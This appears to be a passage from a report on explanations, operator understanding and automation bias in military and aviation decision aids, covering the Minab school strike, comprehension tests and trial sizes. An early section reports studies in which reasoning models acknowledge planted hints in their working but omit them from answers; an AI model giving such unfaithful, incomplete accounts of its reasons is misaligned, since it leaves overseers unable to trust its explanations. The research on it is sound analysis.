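The operator needs a list, prepared beforehand, of what each weapon depends on and whether the software checked it. For this option it could read "Infrared seeker. Cloud over target: not checked." That takes less than two seconds to read, and a battle manager with a weather report could finish the check. The words "not checked" are important because operators will read a blank space as a pass if the display shows only failed checks.

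### Faithful and plausible explanations

A language model could have justified recommending the same infrared weapon by writing that it "offers the best balance of accuracy and availability". That sounds plausible, but a faithful explanation would name what put the weapon ahead of the alternatives.

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by introducing a possible cause for its answer and checking whether the explanation reflects it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a common version of this test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The researchers choose the hinted option at random from those the model did not pick. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should reflect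 that.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied hints to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Three of the models usually acknowledged the hint in the working but hardly ever in the answer:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its working | Acknowledged it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

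An operator with a deadline would see the answer but not the working. Models were also less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. This is worrying for a military staff because a model that has read which plan the commander prefers might recommend that plan and cite only terrain and fuel.

There is no agreed figure for how often reasoning models are faithful. *Lie to Me* found overall faithfulness of 69.7% when it used another language model as the judge. An automatic pipeline that relied partly on matching text patterns put the figure at 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invited the model to flatter someone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual way of counting, arguing that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention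 a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

Both studies used artificial hints, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested only small models. Stronger models have appeared since, so none of these rates should be used in calculations about a particular planning tool. The most relevant finding for designers is that an answer can leave out a cause even when it appears in the model's written reasoning.

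When a language model summarises a planning model's output, the summary may miss the real cause of the recommendation, either because it doesn't match the planner's log or because the log doesn't record what drove the planner. Software can catch some mismatches by confirming that every number, place and weapon in the summary also appears in the log. Checking the log itself takes an experiment on the planner, such as changing the weather and seeing whether the scores change. The language model may also fill gaps in the log with reasons that reports of this kind usually mention, such as the weather.

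A fixed template avoids the danger of an invented reason. Software could fill it from the log to read, "Infrared-guided 81, radar-guided 79. Cloud: not checked." The text is less fluent than a model's, and it can still be wrong if the log is wrong.

### Two advisers and 30 seconds

When advice from several models leads to a bad result, the operator also has to work out which model to stop following. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video-game players, who each commanded one side in a simulated naval battle. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on defence and another how many to send on attack, and each received information only about its own part of the battle.

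Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each. The battle continued while they decided. They could follow the score but couldn't see which decisions had caused it. Each player completed six games after two practice rounds.

The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them later and gradually. Attack timing affected scores less, yet after a bad game players often delayed their attacks and left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to do this after a good game, and the previous result had a statistically significant effect on attack timing (p = .002). After heavy losses, players also moved towards more defensive strategies in general (p = .043).

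Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the blame from how people played. They asked players after each game whether either adviser had made mistakes but did not analyse the answers. A player could have blamed the defence adviser and still thought it safer to keep aircraft in reserve. The best strategy was also only the one that scored highest in these games, and players who departed from the advice received different advice from then on.

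Half the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The analysis combined both groups, so it does not show whether the scores helped players find the weaker adviser. The advisers also gave no reasons. Parakh and Feigh suggest that interfaces should highlight how much each decision contributed to the result. Software could do this between games, without using any of the 30 seconds, by replaying the battle with only the defence changed.

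### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reports put the number of dead at between about 150 and more than 170, most of them children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case. Most of what is public therefore comes from journalists and unnamed officials.

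The accounts largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school shared a block with buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, and The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site had once been part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others on how the site kept its old classification. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old.

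Accounts of the part AI played differ more. The Maven Smart System helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, suggested about that many targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said in March that the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

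Later reports gave AI a larger role. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, adds that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

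These accounts are compatible. Some people could have left a wrong entry in the database, and others could have taken the lack of a warning to mean that Maven had checked it. The second mistake would be automation bias of the omission kind. But nothing published shows how much this expectation affected the decision about Minab, or what Maven displayed about the age of the data. The Decoder says it is also unclear whether anyone started target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

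The main problem was probably not that reviewers had only seconds to decide. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review prepared targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending two minutes checking the age of the data for each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or a little over three hours if ten reviewers split the work. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but sped up its use in decisions and left fewer chances to verify it. That is plausible for a campaign of this size, but nobody can say whether it happened here without the Pentagon's findings.

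A line reading "Newest image: 7 years old" might have prompted someone to request a new one. A line giving the date of the last review could have discouraged that request, since staff had reviewed the building repeatedly without noticing the change. A display connected only to the official database could not have shown the analyst's note from 2019.

### Four remedies and what they cost

**Checking constraints separately** takes the least of the operator's time. A small program tests every option against fixed limits before the operator sees any of them. It could reject infrared weapons when there is cloud, airports with closed runways, and fixed targets without a recent image. The operator reads nothing about checks that an option passes, and one line when the program lacks the data for a check. If 70 of 100 options are valid and the program removes 20 of the 30 invalid ones, 70 of the remaining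 80 are valid, or about 88%.

Such a program catches only the errors that somebody has written a rule for. It can also miss an error caused by a wrong weather report if it uses the same report as the planner. Checking against an outside source reduces this risk. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically compare military targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. For Minab, a search of public information could have turned up the school.

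**A provenance display** shows which data and models led to an output, and how old the data is. The full record for a five-step chain could fill a page, so a live display should show the oldest input that could change the recommendation. For the launcher, this could be "Label from 09:40 photo", which takes one second to read. This works only if every step passes on the time of each input, which the fusion software did not do. The operator also has to judge how old is too old, which may be minutes for a parked truck and months for a building.

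Showing disagreement between models can be informative. Suppose two classifiers choose between "launcher" and "fuel truck", and each is right 90% of the time with independent errors. Both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in 18%. They are right 99% of the time when they agree, but when they disagree each is equally likely to be right, so "launcher" has a 50% chance. With the other figures unchanged, that would put the chain behind the example at about 36%, far below the 85% on the screen.

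The note "Second model: fuel truck" takes a second to read, but resolving the disagreement takes much longer because someone has to look at the photo. As with the two alarms earlier, a second model doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The two then never disagree, and their shared answer is right only 90% of the time.

When the final step uses **readable IF–THEN rules**, the rules that calculate the result also explain it, so software doesn't need to add an explanation afterwards. An added explanation, such as a heat map or a list of influential inputs, comes from a second calculation about the model and can describe the model wrongly.

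*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* tested whether such rules cost accuracy when a crew has to choose an alternate airport. The researchers surveyed professional pilots about their preferences in emergencies and expanded the answers into 7,140 labelled cases. They then compared a neural network with two kinds of *learning classifier system*, software that learns IF–THEN rules from examples:

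| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules with a separate range for each quantity | 78.33% |
| Neural network | 82.20% |
| Rules with an oval region covering several quantities | 86.34% |

A rule with separate ranges could be "IF the crosswind is below 25 knots AND the runway is longer than 2,500 metres, THEN prefer this airport". A pilot can read that and object to it. An oval rule for the same two quantities would look more like this, again with invented numbers:

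((crosswind − 15) / 10)² + ((runway − 3,000) / 800)² < 1

The study recommends the oval rules as the best balance of accuracy and transparency. An engineer can inspect them at a desk, but few pilots could work through one during an engine fire. The rules that a crew could read were about four percentage points less accurate than the neural network. The study also measured accuracy as agreement with labels that the researchers derived from pilots' stated preferences, not as whether the aircraft would land safely at the chosen airport.

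In the launcher example, a four-point loss in the planner would lower the whole chain from about 65% to 62%. Readable rules would be worth that loss if they let operators catch more than three extra errors in every 100 recommendations without rejecting good ones. Such rules would not help with the earlier steps. If the classifier mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, the planner will still choose a weapon suited to a launcher, however clear its rules are.

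The reading times below are estimates for one recommendation.

| Remedy | Extra reading time | Errors it can expose | Main untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate constraint check | None after a pass, about 2 seconds otherwise | Known conflicts, such as cloud and an infrared seeker | The rules cover the errors that will occur |
| Provenance line | 1 to 2 seconds | Old inputs | Operators can tell when data are too old |
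| Disagreement line | 1 second, plus perhaps 15 to look at the photo | Errors that only one model makes | The models fail separately |
| Readable rule | 3 to 5 seconds | A bad final step | Operators can find the flaw in a rule under pressure |

For the launcher, all four would take about 25 seconds to read, half of the 50 seconds the battle manager had for reading in the earlier example. Constraint checks should come first because they usually add no reading time. The provenance and disagreement lines could appear only when an input is old or the models differ, and the readable rule could appear only when the user presses a button.

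The photo may not settle the question before the deadline, and 50 seconds is too short to agree on a policy. The commander should therefore decide in advance what the crew does when one model outputs "launcher" and the other outputs "fuel truck".

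## Testing whether operators have understood

The line "Label from 09:40 photo" helps a battle manager only if they realize the vehicle may have moved since. The quickest check is to ask operators whether the explanation was clear, and their answers expose bad displays. The Dutch research institute TNO (2023) developed a nine-item questionnaire on whether an automated system's information seems clear and unambiguous, and its scores separated good designs from bad ones. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait would probably have called their missile symbol clear, and operators can still draw the wrong conclusion from a line they find clear.

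### The feeling of understanding

People tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, participants felt they knew how a zipper or a bicycle works, but their confidence dropped sharply when they had to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes this work and a later study by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

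One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024), participants who were shown a device's internal parts rated their understanding lower than those who were shown only its outside. A display that reveals more of a machine's workings could therefore teach operators more while lowering their ratings of their own understanding. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) point out that people who do not understand what a technology is doing may not ask for more transparency in a user test.

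Another problem is that readers fill in what short explanations leave out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes earlier research in which users interpreted explanations differently than designers intended, and simplified explanations of single cases led people to overestimate how well they understood the whole model. A pilot who reads "Dublin crosswind 41, limit 38" might assume that the software also checked the wind at Shannon.

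Many studies of understanding still rely on ratings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians how far they agreed that an explanation had improved their understanding of a model. Lists of influential inputs were rated highest. The results show what clinicians value, which was the study's aim, but a clinician who had misunderstood the model could have given the same ratings.

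People's ratings of their own situation awareness are just as unreliable. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. In most comparisons, scores on SART, the most common self-rating scale, did not correlate significantly with people's answers to factual questions about the situation. The scores did correlate with confidence and reported workload, and people who had just done well tended to rate their awareness higher.

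### Six measures of comprehension

Each of these measures can use the Shannon diversion as its test case:

| Measure | What the pilot does | What it disturbs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the simulation | Answers "What is the crosswind at Dublin?" with the displays hidden | Breaks off the flight and hints at what matters | Facts the pilot would look up instead of remembering |
| Predicting the next output | Names the airport the software will choose on another flight | Adds a task that is not part of flying | Whether the pilot would notice that the choice is bad |
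| Asking what would change it | Says how far the wind must drop for the software to choose Dublin | Prompts a thought the pilot might not have had | Whether the pilot would think of it unprompted |
| Planting errors | Accepts or rejects advice based on an old wind report | Makes the pilot more suspicious afterwards | Why the pilot rejected the advice |
| Eye tracking | Flies as usual while a camera follows the eyes | Very little once the equipment is set up | What the pilot made of the information |
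| Time to comprehend | Presses a key when ready to answer | May encourage haste | Whether the pilot is right, unless a question follows |

The best-established method that freezes the simulation is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the task without warning, hides the displays and asks about all three levels of awareness. After the Shannon recommendation, the experimenter could ask what the crosswind at Dublin is, why the software rejected Cork and how much fuel will be left on landing.

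The timing and scoring of a SAGAT test affect what it can show. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight-simulator test with 38 questions, which participants turned away from the displays to answer during six freezes of up to five minutes. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a quiz appeared on each staff member's screen at two set times a day during a military exercise. Set times are convenient, but they allow people to prepare for the quiz. The flight-simulator researchers combined all the answers into one score. In the Army aviator experiment, a single score would have hidden that comprehension was better with the opaque display and projection was better with the transparent one.

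*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM, which leaves the displays on and lets operators answer each question when they are ready. SAGAT detected an expected difference in 94% of studies, and SPAM in 64%. SPAM also interfered with the task or raised workload in six of 15 studies. Endsley developed SAGAT herself, and Moens and colleagues note that the 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across 152 studies the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. Reviewers disagree about whether SAGAT's freezes affect performance.

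Researchers in explainable AI more often measure *simulatability*, or how well people can predict a machine's output using its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see one complete case and predict what the machine would do if the input changed. For example, a tester could ask a pilot what the software would recommend if Dublin's crosswind fell to 36 knots.

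An experienced pilot might answer correctly without having learned anything from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore asks for one prediction without the explanation and then another with it. If the predictors are people, some should make both predictions without the explanation, because thinking about a problem twice may help by itself.

Predicting an AI's output is a demanding test of understanding. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), the online comparison of point and interval counterfactuals described earlier, explanations helped participants while they could see the AI's output. But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well they could mimic the AI, which the researchers took as a sign that little understanding carried over.

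Pilots' time is expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case their scores are no evidence of its quality. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as predictors and gave them explanations from models trained to explain themselves. The explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change an answer were often wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people alongside language models, which seems the minimum before anyone relies on the models alone.

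Predicting the software is also not a pilot's job. A pilot who knows that the software always uses the last hourly weather report could predict it perfectly and never ask whether the report is out of date. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, caution against relying on substitute tasks or ratings. Awareness scores have limits too. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

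Planting errors in the machine's recommendations is the test that comes closest to the real job. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship with the help of an automated adviser. After each recommendation, the students had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre. The adviser was wrong on four of the 32 trials that required a turn, a rate the researchers say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". With only four errors per person, detection rates move in steps of 25 percentage points, so the test is too coarse to assess any one student well. A student who distrusts the adviser can also reject all four wrong recommendations without understanding why they are wrong, so the tester should ask for the reason after each rejection.

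Eye tracking could have shown whether the operator on the Vincennes who reported a descent ever looked at his altitude readout, but not how he interpreted it. Moens and colleagues cite ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation between the two measures. Long looks are especially hard to interpret, since they can mean interest, difficulty or distraction.

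Time to comprehend is the most relevant measure when operators have limited time. But if operators stop the clock themselves, it measures how long they took to feel they had understood, and they may be wrong. The tester therefore has to ask a factual question straight afterwards and report the times for right and wrong answers separately.

### The navigator experiment

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, measured awareness, workload and time to comprehend in the same experiment. They asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. There were 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

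The navigators' awareness improved when the display was more transparent, and their workload did not rise. However, they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included the system's reasoning. Complex traffic raised workload, slowed comprehension and reduced awareness at every level of transparency, except that a more transparent display made up for the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness.

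The 34 navigators in the experiment were professionals. To prepare the display, the researchers had observed and interviewed 11 navigators and held design workshops with five, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment. The 34 navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) had less positive results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They found that added layers of information did not improve all levels of awareness, and they observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

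The abstract reports the delay but not its length in seconds, so the following figures only illustrate its possible effect in other settings. A three-second delay would use up most of the four or five seconds that a TCAS command allows and 6% of the battle manager's 50 seconds of reading time, but a crew with several minutes to choose an airport would hardly notice it. A 15-second delay would be too long for TCAS and would take 30% of the battle manager's reading time. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to time-critical work.

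The finding on workload may not apply in a cockpit either. A navigator who can take a little longer can slow down to do the extra reading, but a pilot with a fixed deadline has to hurry or skip part of it.

Software can sometimes avoid this problem by explaining earlier. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship system that simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps and gives its reasons before the ship needs to turn. Four experienced officers tried it and found its contrastive explanations very useful in encounters with several vessels, although the explanations could add to workload. The same approach would suit a diversion, where software can detect fuel or weather approaching a limit well in advance.

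### A test protocol

A designer testing an airline diversion assistant could proceed in this order:

1. **Choose the decisions.** List what the crew decides with the assistant's help and what they must know to decide well. Experienced captains should agree on the right answers before the trial, because otherwise the assistant's own output tends to become the standard.
2. **Fix the real time limit.** Work backwards from the deadline, and give the crew their normal radio calls and checklists. A test without a deadline shows what pilots can understand at a desk.
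3. **Plant wrong advice at a realistic rate.** Use causes that occur in service, such as an old wind report or a closed runway. Some of these errors should be visible in the explanation and some should not. The ship trials by Jose and colleagues assumed that the system knew every vessel's position perfectly, so they could not test for faulty inputs.
4. **Include a condition without an explanation.** It should have the same recommendations and the same errors. Otherwise nobody can tell what the explanation added to what pilots would have noticed anyway.
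5. **Use qualified operators.** van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 transparency experiments and found that 12 used non-experts, typically students or local volunteers. Students can find a confusing layout, but few would notice that a 41-knot crosswind does not fit the day's weather.
6. **Retest after weeks of use.** By then pilots may read faster, or they may have stopped reading explanations that have always been right. The retest needs new errors, since pilots will remember the old ones.

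In each session, operators should make the decision first, then answer the factual questions, and give their ratings last. The questions should follow the decision because a pilot who has just been asked how old the wind report is will check it on the next flight.

### How many operators a test needs

Suppose pilots reject 60% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, and the designer hopes to raise this to 75%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the test's *power*) and a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each condition is roughly

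*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With these values, the test needs about 150 independent wrong recommendations per condition. If each pilot sees only one, the two conditions need about 300 pilots in total.

Real studies are far smaller. The Learjet trial and the Army aviator experiment each had 24 pilots, and an Air Force Research Laboratory study of explanations from an emergency landing planner had 12. Ternus (2024) tested an advisory system on 18 pilots in an Airbus simulator, with different pilots in each group.

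Giving each pilot more wrong recommendations helps less than it seems to, because a careful pilot tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between two answers from the same pilot is 0.2 and each pilot meets *m* errors, the equivalent number of independent trials is

trials / (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.2)

Two groups of 12 pilots, with 12 errors per pilot, give 144 trials per condition, which would be almost enough if the trials were independent. Because responses from the same pilot are correlated, they are equivalent to only 144 / 3.2 = 45 independent trials. Even with unlimited errors per pilot, that number would not exceed 60. To reach 80% power with 12 errors per pilot, the designer would need about 40 pilots in each group.

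A *within-subject design*, in which every pilot works both with and without the explanation, gets much more out of the same people. It compares each pilot with himself or herself, so a careful pilot raises both scores and the difference between them stays the same. These are approximate results for 24 pilots:

| Design | Wrong recommendations per condition | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|---|
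| Two groups of 12, one error per pilot | 12 | 12% |
| Two groups of 12, 12 errors per pilot | 144 | One in three |
| All 24 in both conditions, 6 errors in each | 144 | 85% |

The last row applies if the explanation helps every pilot equally. If its benefit varies from pilot to pilot with a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance falls to a little over 70%. Pilots can also carry what they learn in one condition into the other. A pilot who learns from an explanation that the software uses old wind reports will still remember this on flights without explanations. Half the pilots should therefore start with the explanation and half without, using two sets of flights of equal difficulty.

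A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. A comparison of two groups of 12 with one error each would miss a real 15-point improvement almost nine times out of ten.

### When errors are rare

These calculations assume that pilots encounter enough errors, which is less likely when the software is good. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a pilot has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of encountering no errors in a session of 20 recommendations.

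| Advice that is wrong | Pilots who meet no error in 20 recommendations | Recommendations needed for 150 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1,500 |
| 3% | 54% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 15,000 |

To test two conditions at the 1% error rate, each of 24 pilots would need to work through 1,250 recommendations, which would take more than 60 hours at three minutes each. If each pilot instead had one session of 20 recommendations, the 24 pilots together would see about five errors.

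The designer can plant errors more often, but pilots who have met three in an hour will look for a fourth. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency gives people more help in catching errors when they expect them. A trial with one error in ten can show which of two displays is better for alert pilots, but it probably overstates how many errors they would catch in service.

A separate trial can address that by giving each pilot a long run of good advice and then a single error. A small sample limits this trial too. Even if all 24 pilots caught the error, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level.

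Airlines can run trials more cheaply, because their pilots already return to the simulator regularly for checks. If each check included one planted error and half the pilots were given the explanation, 300 pilots would provide 150 independent trials per condition. The airline would have to vary the error, since pilots tell one another what came up.

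## Checking whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice

A trial with planted errors has four possible outcomes, because the advice is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or rejects it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Human-factors researchers call accepting bad advice misuse and rejecting good advice disuse. Political scientists and lawyers usually call these outcomes automation bias and algorithm aversion, names that suggest a cause. An operator who accepts a bad target because the commander wants 50 more by midnight has misused the advice, but may have no bias towards machines.

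### More acceptance, same decisions

Suppose pilots receive 100 recommendations to divert, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a pilot who rejects a wrong one always picks a better airport. These invented counts compare two explanations with none:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 49 | 56 | 56 |
| Right advice rejected | 21 | 14 | 14 |
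| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| All advice accepted | 61 | 75 | 62 |
| Correct decisions | 67 | 67 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of accepted recommendations from 61 to 75, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust too. But the pilots still make 67 correct decisions, because they accept seven more good recommendations and seven more bad ones. They would have made 70 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread. If accepting wrong advice does 100 units of harm and rejecting right advice does 50, as in the break-even example, the total harm rises from 2,250 to 2,600.

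The pilots accept almost the same amount of advice with the checkable explanation but make 13 more correct decisions, so a designer who measured only acceptance would choose the wrong explanation.

Two things can change when people accept more advice. They may have become more willing to agree, or their ability to tell good advice from bad may have changed. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

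d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. d′ was 0.78 without an explanation, 0.50 with the persuasive explanation and 1.68 with the checkable one. If the persuasive explanation had only made pilots more willing to agree, they would have accepted about 16 of the 30 wrong recommendations. They accepted 19, so it also made them worse at spotting errors.

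Where time allows, a trial should also record what operators would have done without the advice. If a pilot had already chosen Shannon, accepting advice to go there does not show reliance on the machine.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues recorded participants' first answers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022.

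Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. After each answer, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

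The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer by looking. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

Those percentages are easy to misread because the denominator appears to include trials in which the AI's advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, which implies about 524 trials with AI advice. The reported denominator, 516, is close to that total. Counting only the trials with wrong advice should roughly double both rates.

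Kahn and colleagues' further analysis of the 870 trials with wrong AI advice supports this. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), so cadets still made the error less than half as often. These adjusted figures are the better ones to quote.

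The figures for rejecting correct advice need more adjustment. They seem to count as a rejection any trial in which the participant kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. Counted this way, the 229 rejections make up almost nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice, assuming about half of the 516 trials had it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

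The practice rounds, where cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52% (hardly better than chance), allow a rough correction. If both groups did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, cadets who started with a wrong answer kept it about half the time when the AI gave the right one, and civilians about four-fifths of the time. So the cadets may have used good advice much better than the civilians, even though the published percentages are almost the same. The real rounds had a time limit, so the cadets probably started with more wrong answers, and the true figure for them is probably worse than half. Either way, the study does not show that cadets reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

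The adviser was right only half the time in a choice between two answers, so its advice was no better than chance, although participants had no way of knowing that. A cadet who was right more than half the time would have scored better by never changing an answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people treat a machine that is nearly always right, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which consistently accurate machines led to more automation bias.

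Participants also read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still undergoing it. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians made no real distinction. It hardly mattered to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded confidence, and outside the laboratory testing is a good reason to trust a system more. But the cue described the adviser in general and did not explain its recommendations, so it could not help anyone find out which one was wrong.

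It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI explanation, because knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the full sample of 9,000, reliance had followed a pattern like the overconfidence of beginners, in which a little knowledge does more harm than none. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the civilians, all came from one institution, and volunteered for a small bonus on their course grade.

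### Approving more strikes

The largest experimental study of soldiers and machine advice is *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a targeting interface in military use, and 2,015 Israeli military personnel used it to judge proposed strikes in two experiments. The intelligence came either from the machine or from human intelligence officers.

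*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily when the source was a machine than when it was a human, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed this gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract, which adds that the explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". A reader's notes on the same page describe the extra detail as three pieces of source data for each strike.

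Source data could close the gap without improving operators' judgement. Suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that source data raises approvals from 50 to 62. Anywhere from none to all of the 12 extra strikes could be justified. To measure judgement, the researchers would need to know which strikes were right, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay describes a standard for deciding that. Shereshevsky also notes that approvals were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. None of those traits improves the evidence for a strike, which is a good reason not to treat approval as a measure of judgement.

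The result also compares trust in the machine with trust in people, so it cannot show whether participants trusted the machine too little. They may have trusted their human colleagues too much, as the officer advising the captain of the Vincennes did. They could even have been too wary of the machine compared with their colleagues and still have approved too many of its bad strikes.

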